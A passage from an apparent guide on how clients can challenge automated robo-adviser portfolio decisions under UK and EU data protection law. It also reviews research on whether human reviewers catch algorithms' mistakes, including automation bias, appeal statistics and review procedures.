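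A fee guarantee is a poor substitute for a review because the refund can be much smaller than the gain a client missed. Charles Schwab (2026) refunds eligible fees on some of its managed services if a client with a concern asks within 90 days of the charge. At 0.25% a year, three months' fees on a £100,000 account come to about £62. If shares rose by 5% after the sale of 2 March, the retired client would have missed a gain of £1,500.

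These American terms don't show what a British or EU service would offer, and a British client may have a right her contract doesn't mention. Where Article 22C applies, the firm must enable human intervention whatever the size of her account. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (31 March 2026) also requires firms to apply the safeguards consistently, not at their discretion in each case. A British robo-adviser could still charge for regular advice, but it would find it hard to defend reserving its only reviewer for clients with £50,000.

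### What the client should do

The quickest remedy is often for the client to correct her own profile, but this has drawbacks. The correction may overwrite the evidence of what went wrong, and it may set off another trade before anyone has reviewed the first. At Betterment, for example, a client can choose a different allocation from the recommended one, but the software then rebalances her account, which can realise taxable gains. If she wants a review, she should take these steps before editing anything:

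1. Save the trade notice, the profile page, her questionnaire answers and the record of the trades. A screenshot that shows an income of £0 could be her best evidence.
2. Stop further automated trades if the service allows it, and otherwise ask the firm to do so. Betterment clients can turn off some automated features, and can ask it to rebalance only when money enters or leaves the account.
3. Name the decision by its date, amount and account. If a new risk profile caused the trade, she should name both, or the reviewer may check only whether the trade matched the profile.
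4. Say which fact is wrong or missing and attach proof. "I have a pension of £1,500 a month" gives a reviewer more to work with than "this is too cautious for me".
5. Say what outcome she wants, and whether she is ordering a trade now or waiting for the review.
6. Ask for a person who has the power to change the decision, since a support agent could otherwise answer with an explanation and close the case.
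7. Cite the right she relies on. In Britain this is Article 22C of the UK GDPR, and in the EU it is Article 22(3) of the GDPR. An American client can ask whether the firm relies on Rule 3a-4 and, if so, request a consultation with staff who know her account.

Leaving the service is a slow way to stop trading. Vanguard doesn't let clients place their own orders while it manages their accounts. If a client asks to leave while trades are pending, her account can stay locked for up to four business days, and further automated trades may still go through.

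The retired client could write:

> On 2 March 2026 you sold £30,000 of shares in my account and bought bonds, after recording my retirement and lowering my risk profile. Please review both the new profile and the sale. You appear to have left out my pension of £1,500 a month, which does not depend on the market. I attach a statement. Please make no more automated trades in this account until you have decided, but continue to pay any withdrawals I request. If the profile was wrong, please correct it, move my portfolio to the mix the corrected profile supports and compensate me for any loss. I am not instructing you to buy the shares back today. Please give this to someone with the authority to change both decisions, and tell me which facts produced the new profile. I am relying on Article 22C of the UK GDPR and on your duty to give me a suitable portfolio. Please also record this as a complaint.

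She doesn't ask the firm to restore 60% in shares, because the pension may support a different figure. She also cites the suitability rules in case the firm argues that a person was involved in the sale or that its effect wasn't significant. Recording a complaint starts a separate process with its own deadlines, which matters if she later takes the dispute outside the firm.

A client can use Article 22C without knowing about it, so a firm that waited for her to name it would be rejecting valid requests. The ICO recognises that people who challenge a decision may in practice be using all their rights under the article at once.

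### Sorting the message

The firm should acknowledge the message the same day if it can, giving a reference number and a named contact. Someone then has to work out what the client is asking for, and one message may need several responses.

| What the client writes | How the firm should treat it |
|---|---|
| "Buy my shares back today" | An instruction, and probably a complaint. Staff should ask whether she thinks a fact is wrong, because the software may sell again if nobody corrects the profile |
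| "You've forgotten my pension" | A request for review, although she doesn't use the word |
| "Your questionnaire makes no sense for retired people" | A complaint about the form. Staff should also check whether it gave her the wrong profile |
| "Why have you sold my shares? I want them back" | A request for an explanation and possibly an order to buy. Staff should call her that day |
| "I'm retired now, does that change anything?" | New information. Nobody has made a decision yet, so staff can ask about other income before the software acts |

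The retired client might have sent the message in the fourth row if she had no example to follow. If the firm treats it as an order and the reviewer later finds that 30% in shares was right, the firm has to sell the shares again. If the firm treats it as a question and prices rise, she can say that she told the firm to buy. The firm should make a short phone call to ask which she meant, and record her answer.

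### Freezing the account and setting priorities

While the review is open, the firm should suspend every automated action that depends on the disputed decision. For the retired client, those actions are rebalancing towards the 30% target, any tax-loss selling and any unsent orders. Withdrawals should continue, along with the sales needed to fund them. The firm can apply lighter identity checks to a request to freeze trading than to a withdrawal, because no money leaves the account.

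A freeze on 4 March would leave her with 30% in shares, because the sale had already happened. If she wanted to hold more in shares while she waited, she could still give a client override. The firm should explain that she would probably bear any loss on the extra shares if the reviewer confirmed the lower profile.

Staff should rank requests by how much harm a delay could do. Requests about an order that hasn't gone out yet come first, because staff can still cancel it. Requests involving forced sales or clients who need their money within weeks are also urgent. A dispute about a profile that hasn't yet caused a trade can usually wait a few days if the freeze is in place.

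Tax can create a deadline that support staff wouldn't notice. Under British capital gains tax rules, a client who buys the same shares back within 30 days of selling them calculates her gain from the repurchase price instead of the original cost. If the firm bought the retired client's shares back by 1 April at close to the price it sold them for, most of her £8,000 gain would be deferred. The firm should therefore review her case before a similar one in a tax-free account.

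### The one-month limit

According to the ICO's draft, a firm must act on a request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the client has made several. It must tell the client about the extension within the first month and explain why it needs the time. The EU GDPR sets the same limits.

To meet the deadline, the firm must act on the request, not just acknowledge it. A shortage of reviewers is not one of the two grounds for an extension. A firm would struggle to call the retired client's request complex, since the reviewer needs only to read a pension statement and reassess one profile.

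At the earlier figure of 15% a year for share volatility, a typical move on £30,000 is about 4.3% (15% ÷ √12), or £1,300, over one month and 7.5%, or £2,250, over three months. If prices rise and the firm was at fault, it may have to pay for the delay as well as the original mistake. A target of five working days makes more sense for a recent trade.

For the message of 4 March, the dates would be:

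| Date in 2026 | What should happen | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 March | The firm acknowledges the message, freezes automated trades and tells her when to expect an answer | Suggested practice |
| Friday 6 March | A reviewer has the case, and the client has a full explanation if the original notice lacked one | Suggested practice |
| Wednesday 11 March | The reviewer decides | Suggested target of five working days |
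| Wednesday 1 April | Last day to buy the shares back within 30 days of the sale | Capital gains tax rules |
| Thursday 2 April | Last working day before the month ends on 4 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend | UK GDPR |
| Thursday 4 June | Latest date if the firm can justify the full extension | UK GDPR |

A firm that works only to the data protection deadline could meet it and still miss the tax date. It should give the client its own target date as well as the legal limit, so she knows when to follow up.

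### Explaining the specific decision

Where Article 22C applies, the firm must give the client an explanation specific to her case, even if she doesn't ask for one. The ICO says the firm must explain how it reached the decision and what the impact is. It should say which factors contributed, whether it used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result.

The ICO gives the example of an automated loan decision. The applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified before she could challenge the result. For an investment client, the equivalent is the list of facts behind the risk score, including those the software recorded as zero.

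A notice on 2 March that read only "We have updated your portfolio to match your new risk profile" would leave those facts out. A better notice would be:

> We lowered your risk profile because you told us that you had retired. To assess how much you could afford to lose, our software used only information that you gave us: an income of £0, this account of £100,000 and the date when you expect to need the money. Your target for shares fell from 60% to 30%, so on 2 March we sold £30,000 of shares, with a gain of about £8,000 that may be taxable. You can reply to this message to correct anything here, send us more information, contest the decision or ask for a person to review it.

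The figure of £0 would alert most people with a pension. The last sentence also matters, because the firm must tell clients how to use these rights, and the ICO thinks it should do so when it gives them the decision. Clients could easily miss a paragraph in terms they accepted years earlier.

To write such a notice, the firm needs to keep records of how the system reached its decision. The ICO recommends a system with an audit trail that shows the key decision points and the factors considered at each. If the system compared alternatives, the firm should understand why it selected one over the others. For a fixed points table, the firm could store the answers, the score for each, the resulting band, the old and new targets, and the order. It should also keep the version of the table in use that day, because rerunning her answers through a later version could produce a different score.

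A good explanation can also reduce the number of reviews. The ICO says people may use their rights unnecessarily when the information they receive is incomplete or unclear. A client who sees that the firm has all her facts right may accept a result she dislikes, and one who finds an error can send the proof with her first message.

### How requests get lost

A chatbot may fail to recognise a request for review because clients seldom use the term. If the retired client types "you've sold my shares and I live on my pension", a bot that reacts to the word "pension" might send her an article about pension transfers. The Paypers reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice include launching automated customer journeys without enough testing. A firm could test its chatbot with 100 real objections, including angry, misspelt and indirect ones, and count how many it passes to a person. For 30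 days after a large automated sale, the firm could also send any message about a trade straight to staff.

If a firm counts a chatbot conversation as resolved when the client stops replying, it counts clients who gave up in the same way as clients who got an answer.

Clients may also put relevant information in the wrong place. Betterment lets clients note the context of a transaction in an Investing Journal, but tells them that the entries don't feed directly into its advice to individual clients. A client who mentions her pension there might reasonably believe she has told her adviser. A firm that offers a notes field should either have staff read the entries or say beside the field that nobody will act on them.

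Messages that do reach a person can get stuck with a support agent who has no authority over portfolios. Betterment's support associates, for example, aren't licensed to give financial advice, even to Premium clients. But an agent can pass on a request without judging it. Agents need to be able to log the request, freeze automated trades and assign the case to a reviewer, but they should not be able to close it themselves. Betterment already pays support staff for referring clients to the team that handles transfers of money into the firm, and a firm that can route sales leads to specialists can route objections the same way.

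Online-only services create further barriers for vulnerable clients. Vanguard requires clients to have internet access and an active email address, and it reserves the right to stop managing the portfolio of someone who doesn't respond. A client in hospital could miss both the notice of a trade and the later request to confirm her details. The FCA's list of poor practice also includes excluding vulnerable consumers by default, and the ICO expects firms to consider people's characteristics and needs when deciding how they can put their case. A firm should let a client, or someone who holds the client's power of attorney, request a review by phone or letter without logging in first.

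The number of review requests a firm logs is a weak guide to whether its clients are satisfied. Suppose a firm changes the share target of 120 clients by more than 15 percentage points in a year and logs no requests. Those clients may all have been content, or the firm may have missed their objections. To find out, staff could check every message those clients sent in the month after the change against the log. If a chatbot discarded objections, the firm should also consider whether to report it, since the FCA wants incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses.

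## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Suppose the retired client's message reaches a reviewer on Friday 6 March, and he has her file, her pension statement and the power to change her profile and portfolio. He could still side with the software when it is wrong. Researchers have studied how often people do this, but mostly in lending, medicine and criminal justice rather than investing.

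The most useful figure would be the overturn rate for automated portfolio decisions, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The nearest official figures cover deficient advisers and firms' use of AI agents, not overturned decisions. A firm that doesn't promise to reconsider individual decisions may have no rate to publish, so clients will probably have to ask how often its reviewers change decisions.

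The answer would need careful interpretation. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, gets 50 of them wrong, and a person reviews all 1,000. The table compares two reviewers who each change 49 decisions.

| | Careful reviewer | Erratic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions put right | 30 | 10 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 19 | 39 |
| Overturn rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 39 | 79 |

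A reviewer who wrongly overturns too many of the software's correct decisions leaves clients worse off than no review. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the software's error rate is 5%, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors adds more errors than they remove once they overturn more than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the error rate is 1%, the limit for the same reviewer is about 0.6%.

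### Bankers with the same facts as the machine

The study closest to the situation of a portfolio manager with the final say took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than a million past loans. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans kept out of the training.

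In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a set of 24. They rated the risk and recommended for or against investing, then saw the AI's risk rating and decided again. To encourage care, the researchers drew one recommendation at random from each round and paid €10 if it was correct. The bankers' judgements moved towards the AI's, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the AI's. On average, the bankers were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

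The researchers take this as evidence that bankers with the final say don't spoil good advice. But the bankers didn't improve the results by disagreeing with the AI either. About 81 of the 270 final recommendations differed from the AI's, and because each borrower either repaid or defaulted, either the banker or the AI was right in each case. A loss of three points implies that the bankers were right in roughly 36 of these cases and the AI in 45, so the bankers did about as well as a coin toss would have.

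The study's design partly explains this result. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI, including the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and could not call the borrower to learn more. A portfolio reviewer who only rereads the client's questionnaire also has no more information than the automated system.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those that went through the human process, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did worse than the algorithm on riskier and more complicated loans, which many firms would choose to send to a person. The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment compared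 people with an algorithm and did not test how well they check its work.

A much larger body of experiments points to the same conclusion. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged.

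| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |

Software therefore helped people a good deal, but giving them the final say over better software made the results worse. The lower rows are more relevant to robo-advice than the top one, because robo-advice starts with the software.

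One of the pooled studies tested people on two tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Explanations and confidence scores, often added to help people judge an AI's advice, made no significant difference on average.

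A portfolio decision contains both sorts of task. The reviewer should be better than the software at finding out whether a client has a pension, but he is probably worse at forecasting the return on shares. If he responds to her request by trying to improve on the optimiser, the −0.54 suggests he may make the result worse. It seems sensible to give each side the part it does better, though only three of the experiments divided the work that way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. Results varied so much between experiments that none of the averages predicts what would happen at a particular firm.

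### Lenders who knew their customers

People do better when they have information that the software lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The others continued to see only the model's figures.

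Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Nearly all of the gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably knew least. Discretion made no measurable difference with public companies or with private ones that were on social media. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose final limits were furthest from the model's. In one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

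Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A reviewer at an investment firm similarly has a second motive, to find that the software was right, if overturning its decision means his firm has to compensate the client.

This evidence is encouraging for the retired client because her pension is the sort of fact that a model can lack. But two months is a short time to judge credit, the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The suppliers also dealt with their customers regularly and stood to lose their own money, whereas a portfolio manager may never have heard of the client before her message arrives. He will know more than the software only if she tells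 him or he asks.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in small-business lending. It used records from an online lender whose loan officers decide each application after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision drew on soft information, meaning impressions and facts that are hard to record in a database, and less when their own interests were likely to differ from their employer's.

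### Automation bias

A reviewer who has the right facts may still fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewers are prone to this bias because they begin after the software has decided, and its answer is usually the first thing in the file.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the order matters. They showed 150 members of the public in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing towards guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers wrote the answers of a supposed AI, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

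Half the participants judged each case before they saw the AI's answer. On the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of them were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own judgement. But this advantage didn't last. Once the early judges had seen the AI's answer and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right rating, against 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

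Of the 150 people, 25 ended up endorsing the AI's wrong answer and 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 chose "medium", although the statements mostly pointed clearly one way. A portfolio reviewer could compromise in a similar way. If the facts support restoring 60% in shares and the software has chosen 30%, the reviewer may settle on 45%. That would look like independent judgement but still leave the client with the wrong portfolio.

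Seeing the AI's answer first helped people when that answer was right. In the first two cases, 63.2% of those who saw it first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. A firm that hides the software's answer from its reviewers may therefore catch more of the software's errors but also introduce new ones.

These participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and professionals might be harder to sway. But Agudo and colleagues cite figures from RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict which inmates will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The figures don't cover the same people, since officials also review inmates with low ratings, so they don't prove that anyone deferred to the system. Still, they make it hard to believe that officials agreed so often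 because the system was so accurate. The officials probably didn't know about the 18%, because RisCanvi doesn't display it.

The newest studies test ways to make people more sceptical of AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. In medicine, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments and concludes that such warnings make people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. A warning costs an investment firm almost nothing, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will overturn more correct decisions. To know whether the warning had worked, a firm would need to count both the bad decisions reviewers missed and the good ones they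 overturned.

### Faults that no single file reveals

The European Commission's experiment on human oversight is harder to interpret, partly because the Commission's summaries differ in emphasis. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's unit for policy experiments, reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, and that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. Earlier, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice.

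Both can be true, since people who mostly ignore advice will ignore it whether it is good or bad. The experiment suggests that the professionals couldn't tell a fair system from a biased one, or didn't act on the difference, but it doesn't prove that professionals defer blindly to machines.

The experiment measured discrimination, which portfolio reviewers seldom look for. But discrimination, like a flaw in a client questionnaire, is easier to see across many decisions than in one. A reviewer can learn from a single file that a client has a pension, but someone has to compare the files of retired clients to discover that the questionnaire overlooks everyone's pension. Without that comparison, reviewers would miss the flaw however carefully they checked each file.

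### Reading the results of appeals

American health insurance shows how people use a right of appeal on a large scale. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people, doctors often need the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in January 2025 that insurers had decided nearly 50 million such requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million of them, wholly or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

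Successful appeals make up 9.6% of all refusals and failed ones 2.1%. Nobody appealed against the other 88.3%. The insurers' error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 97.9%, if every one was mistaken. The appeal figures alone can't narrow that range. About four in five appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people choose which ones to appeal and a doctor is more likely to appeal a strong case.

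A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was unreasonable, since the doctor may have sent documents that the insurer had never seen. These figures also don't measure how often people correct machines, because even when insurers use software, a doctor or another qualified professional has to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The lesson for investing is about who appeals.

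Suppose the firm's system moves the share target of 120 clients by more than 15 percentage points in a year and gets 12 of them wrong. Six of those 12 clients ask for a review, as do three whose new target is right. If the reviewer decides every case correctly, the overturn rate is six out of nine, or 67%, while the system's error rate is 12 out of 120, or 10%. Now suppose the firm makes reviews easier to request, and four more clients with wrong targets come forward, along with 20 whose targets are right. The reviewer corrects ten mistakes instead of six, but the overturn rate drops to 10 out of 33, or 30%.

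Market movements also distort a firm's overturn rate. The retired client is much more likely to complain about the sale of her shares if they go up afterwards. If they fall, the omission of her pension will have saved her money, and she may never look into it. A client whose profile is too adventurous will be content as long as prices rise. The overturn rate could therefore change sharply from one year to the next even if neither the firm's software nor its reviewers had changed.

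To estimate the error rate, the firm would need to review a random sample that includes clients who didn't complain. Even then, the estimate would depend on reviewers recognising the errors.

Official British figures measure how many organisations check AI outputs, but not how many decisions those checks change. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from March, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In it, 84% said that they check AI outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO still considers that practice varies widely. The organisations were describing their own checks. Uber also described its own two-person check, and still lost in the Amsterdam appeal court. Many of the organisations surveyed also don't make solely automated decisions about people.

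According to the assessment, when an automated decision goes wrong, the individual often bears the cost rather than the organisation. A firm that doesn't bear the cost of mistakes has less reason to pay for good reviewers.

### What makes a review seem fair

Clients may value a review even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options varied in who carried out the review, how long it took and whether the person affected could take part. People preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to participate. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it more likely to produce a result in their favour.

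*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) examined the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision, in a study where 267 people considered a loan application. An explanation made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight by itself had no detectable effect.

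The two results can be reconciled, because Lyons and colleagues asked about a person who would hear an appeal, whereas oversight of a loan application mostly happens out of the applicant's sight. People seem to care about being able to put their case to someone, and knowing that an employee is watching the system seems to be a weak substitute. On this evidence, the retired client would get more from a ten-minute call about her pension than from a notice saying that a portfolio manager had approved the sale. Neither study involved investors, and both asked about imagined decisions, so someone who has really lost money could react more strongly.

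In the second part of their study, Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers of the German savings bank €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of being paid the real result. Some customers received the AI's advice, and others received advice that bankers had produced with the AI. On the four loans where the two sets of advice were identical, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time when a banker had been involved and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone.

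A follow-up online experiment found no sign that people thought the banker had improved the advice. They seemed to follow it because a human's involvement made them feel more emotional trust in its source, particularly when the investment was risky. The extra trust made them money because the advice was right about seven loans out of ten, but it would have lost them money if the advice had been wrong that often.

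### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks it is dangerous to trust human oversight to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise public-sector algorithms. He argued that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and then blame the employee supervising it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

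The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that an AI makes about them, much as they can challenge decisions by officials. Letting people contest a decision can correct errors and treats them as entitled to an answer. Kaminski and Urban also want the right to have substance, and one of their models is the American law on disputed credit card charges, which lists the errors that a cardholder can complain about and sets deadlines for the card company's reply.

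Much of the evidence on routine oversight supports Green. Reviewers who had only the machine's facts added nothing at the German bank, and people given the final say over a better AI usually made its results worse. The finding that customers trusted advice more because a banker was involved comes close to demonstrating false assurance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that adding a person to an automated process doesn't by itself produce better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

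Green's argument is weaker against a review that the client starts. She brings a fact the software lacked, which puts the reviewer in roughly the same position as the suppliers with the slider. Green was also writing about governments, whose decisions people can't escape by switching to a competitor. Robo-adviser clients can switch, although that won't recover money they have already lost to a mistaken sale.

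Kaminski and Urban's case is strongest where the client has something to add. The success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals at least shows that appeals can change many decisions, though not how many were wrong to begin with. Kaminski and Urban's preference for substantive rules also suits the retired client's situation, because Article 22C only gets her a reviewer and the suitability rules give that reviewer a standard to apply.

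The weakness of relying on a right to contest is that many people never use it. Nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage refusals went unchallenged, even though the patients' doctors could have appealed for them. A robo-adviser's client usually has nobody who can do this. Kaminski and Urban accept that individual challenges need to work alongside regulation of the whole system. Correcting the retired client's profile, for example, would leave the faulty questionnaire in use.

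## Carrying out, staffing and testing the review

The reviewer who opens the retired client's file on 6 March has to decide what should happen to her account. He also has to find out why the software got her profile wrong, because the same fault may have affected every other client who recorded a retirement.

### The steps in order

A review of a risk profile could run like this:

1. Read the client's facts and the evidence she has sent, without opening the software's score.
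2. Ask her about anything the file leaves out.
3. Write down the profile that seems right for her, with the main reason.
4. Open the software's answer and compare the two.
5. If they differ, find the cause.
6. Confirm or change the decision.
7. Give the client the result and the reasons.
8. Record what happened at each step.

The reviewer writes down his own view first because people in the Spanish experiment with criminal cases judged better before seeing the AI's wrong answer than after. He will learn from the client's message that the firm lowered her profile and sold shares, but intake staff can still keep the score and the new target out of the papers he reads first.

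Suppose the firm scores tolerance and capacity out of ten and uses the lower score. A score of 6 leads to 60% in shares and a score of 3 to 30%. The client's tolerance is 6. Her statement confirms a pension of £1,500 a month, and she tells the reviewer by phone that she spends about £1,700. She therefore needs £200 a month from the account, or 2.4% of it a year, so he scores her capacity at 7. Her tolerance is lower, so he writes down a profile of 6. He then finds that the software scored her capacity at 3, which would be sensible for someone with no income, whose spending would use up £100,000 in about five years.

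The difference could have several causes, and the reviewer has to check the stored answers and the scoring rules to tell which one applies.

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The box for total income holds £0, although she receives £1,500 a month | Corrects the entry and reruns the score |
| Missing fact | The form asks only about salary, so £0 is true but incomplete | Scores her capacity by hand and reports the gap in the form |
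| Faulty rule | Her pension is on file, but the points table gives no credit for it | Sets the profile by hand and asks for a check of every client the rule has affected |
| Defensible judgement | The facts and rules are sound, and he would have given a 5 where the software gave a 6 | Confirms the profile and explains it |

The first three causes would have produced the same sale on 2 March, but a gap in the form or a faulty rule will also affect the next client who retires. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests that firms keep a fallback for when a reviewer's finding casts doubt on the whole system, such as switching to manual work while developers fix it. Here the firm could stop the software from changing the profile of anyone who records a retirement, and have staff assess those clients until the form asks about pensions.

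The letter to the client should answer the point she raised. On 11 March the reviewer might write:

> We have changed our decision. When we lowered your risk profile, we treated your income as £0. You have a pension of £1,500 a month and spend about £1,700, so you need about £2,400 a year from this account. On those facts your profile should have stayed at 6, with a target of 60% in shares. We have corrected it. We will contact you today about the shares we sold and any loss this caused.

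A letter that confirms a decision needs as much detail as one that changes it. If she spent £2,500 a month, she would need £12,000 a year from the account, or 12% of it, and a target of 30% might well be right. A letter saying only "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" wouldn't tell her whether anyone had considered the pension. It should say that the reviewer counted the pension and explain why it didn't change the decision.

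In its toolkit, the ICO asks firms to log each override with the reasons, including what the reviewer considered. Firms should also log the cases in which reviewers agreed with the software, because those are the cases where a court or regulator is most likely to suspect a token review, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. Each entry should record the reviewer's first view, the time it was written, the software's score, the cause of any difference between the two, the evidence and the hours spent.

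### The decision then and the portfolio now

The reviewer has to judge whether the firm's decision was right given what it knew, or should have found out, on 2 March, and whether the portfolio is right for the client today. These questions are easy to confuse, but the answers can differ if her circumstances have changed between the sale and the review.

| Right on 2 March? | Right now? | Example | Result |
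|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The firm counted the pension, but the client spends £2,500 a month | Confirm the profile and the portfolio |
| Yes | No | The client had no pension, but inherited £80,000 on 5 March | Raise the profile from now on. The sale was not a mistake |
| No | Yes | The firm missed the pension, but on 5 March the client agreed to buy a flat within a year | Keep 30% in shares, and record that the sale was a mistake |
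| No | No | The firm missed the pension, and nothing else has changed | Correct the profile and the portfolio |

The first answer mainly affects whether the firm owes the client compensation, and the second determines what it should do with her money. If the reviewer asks only about today, the client in the third row could be left without redress, while asking only about 2 March could leave the client in the second row with too few shares.

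A review that judges a decision by what the firm knew has to include what the firm should have asked. Otherwise a firm could defend any decision by pointing to a form with few questions. Under the European suitability rules, a form with no place to record a pension is part of the error.

Prices since the sale don't affect the answer to the first question. If shares had fallen by 10% by 6 March, the sale would have saved the client £3,000, but her capacity for loss on 2 March would be the same. It would be better for the reviewer to answer that question before checking those prices.

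Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw a related distinction for decisions such as loans. They call a refusal normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if her details supported a high enough chance of repayment and the lender's model misjudged it. If an applicant with every sign against her is refused, then wins the lottery and so would have repaid, the refusal is normatively but not epistemically incorrect, because nobody could have predicted the win from the evidence. Similarly, a rise in share prices after 2 March makes the sale costly but does not show that the profile was wrong.

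### Who can carry out the review

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 sets conditions for reviewers under Article 22C, most worded as things a firm "should" do.

| Condition in the ICO's draft | In the retired client's case |
|---|---|
| Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The reviewer can correct her profile, and the portfolio manager has to act on his finding |
| Training and qualifications to understand the system's outputs, limits and risks, including bias | He can judge capacity for loss and knows how the points table arrived at a 3 |
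| Access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used | He sees the answers she gave as well as the score |
| Consideration of any further evidence from the client | He weighs her pension statement together with the stored answers |
| A record of how he reviewed the decision | The log shows his first view, the cause he found and his reasons |

Among an automated firm's usual staff, an adviser with delegated power to change profiles comes closest to meeting the draft's conditions. These conditions resemble those in older European guidelines, which the ICO has quoted as requiring a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

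According to the draft, a firm's own checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the client has to be able to start the review herself. A firm that samples 5% of its decisions every month still has to review a decision about her portfolio when she asks.

The authority to override an AI system is of little use to a reviewer who fears the consequences of using it. In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that their employer would not penalise them for overriding an AI system, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, explains why this confidence may be rare. A reviewer who changes the machine's decision has to tell his organisation why a system that usually performs well was unreliable this time. Sarra expects him to confirm the decision every time,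 because then he has nothing to explain.

A firm can reduce that imbalance by asking reviewers for the same kind of written reasons whether they uphold or overturn a decision. It can also keep reviewers out of the team that runs the automated service, and avoid tying their bonuses to how often they overturn decisions. The ICO's toolkit likewise calls for independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions, with reporting lines set out in their job descriptions. Under the toolkit, a firm that pays an outside company to do the reviews should check that the company does them as directed and at the right stage.

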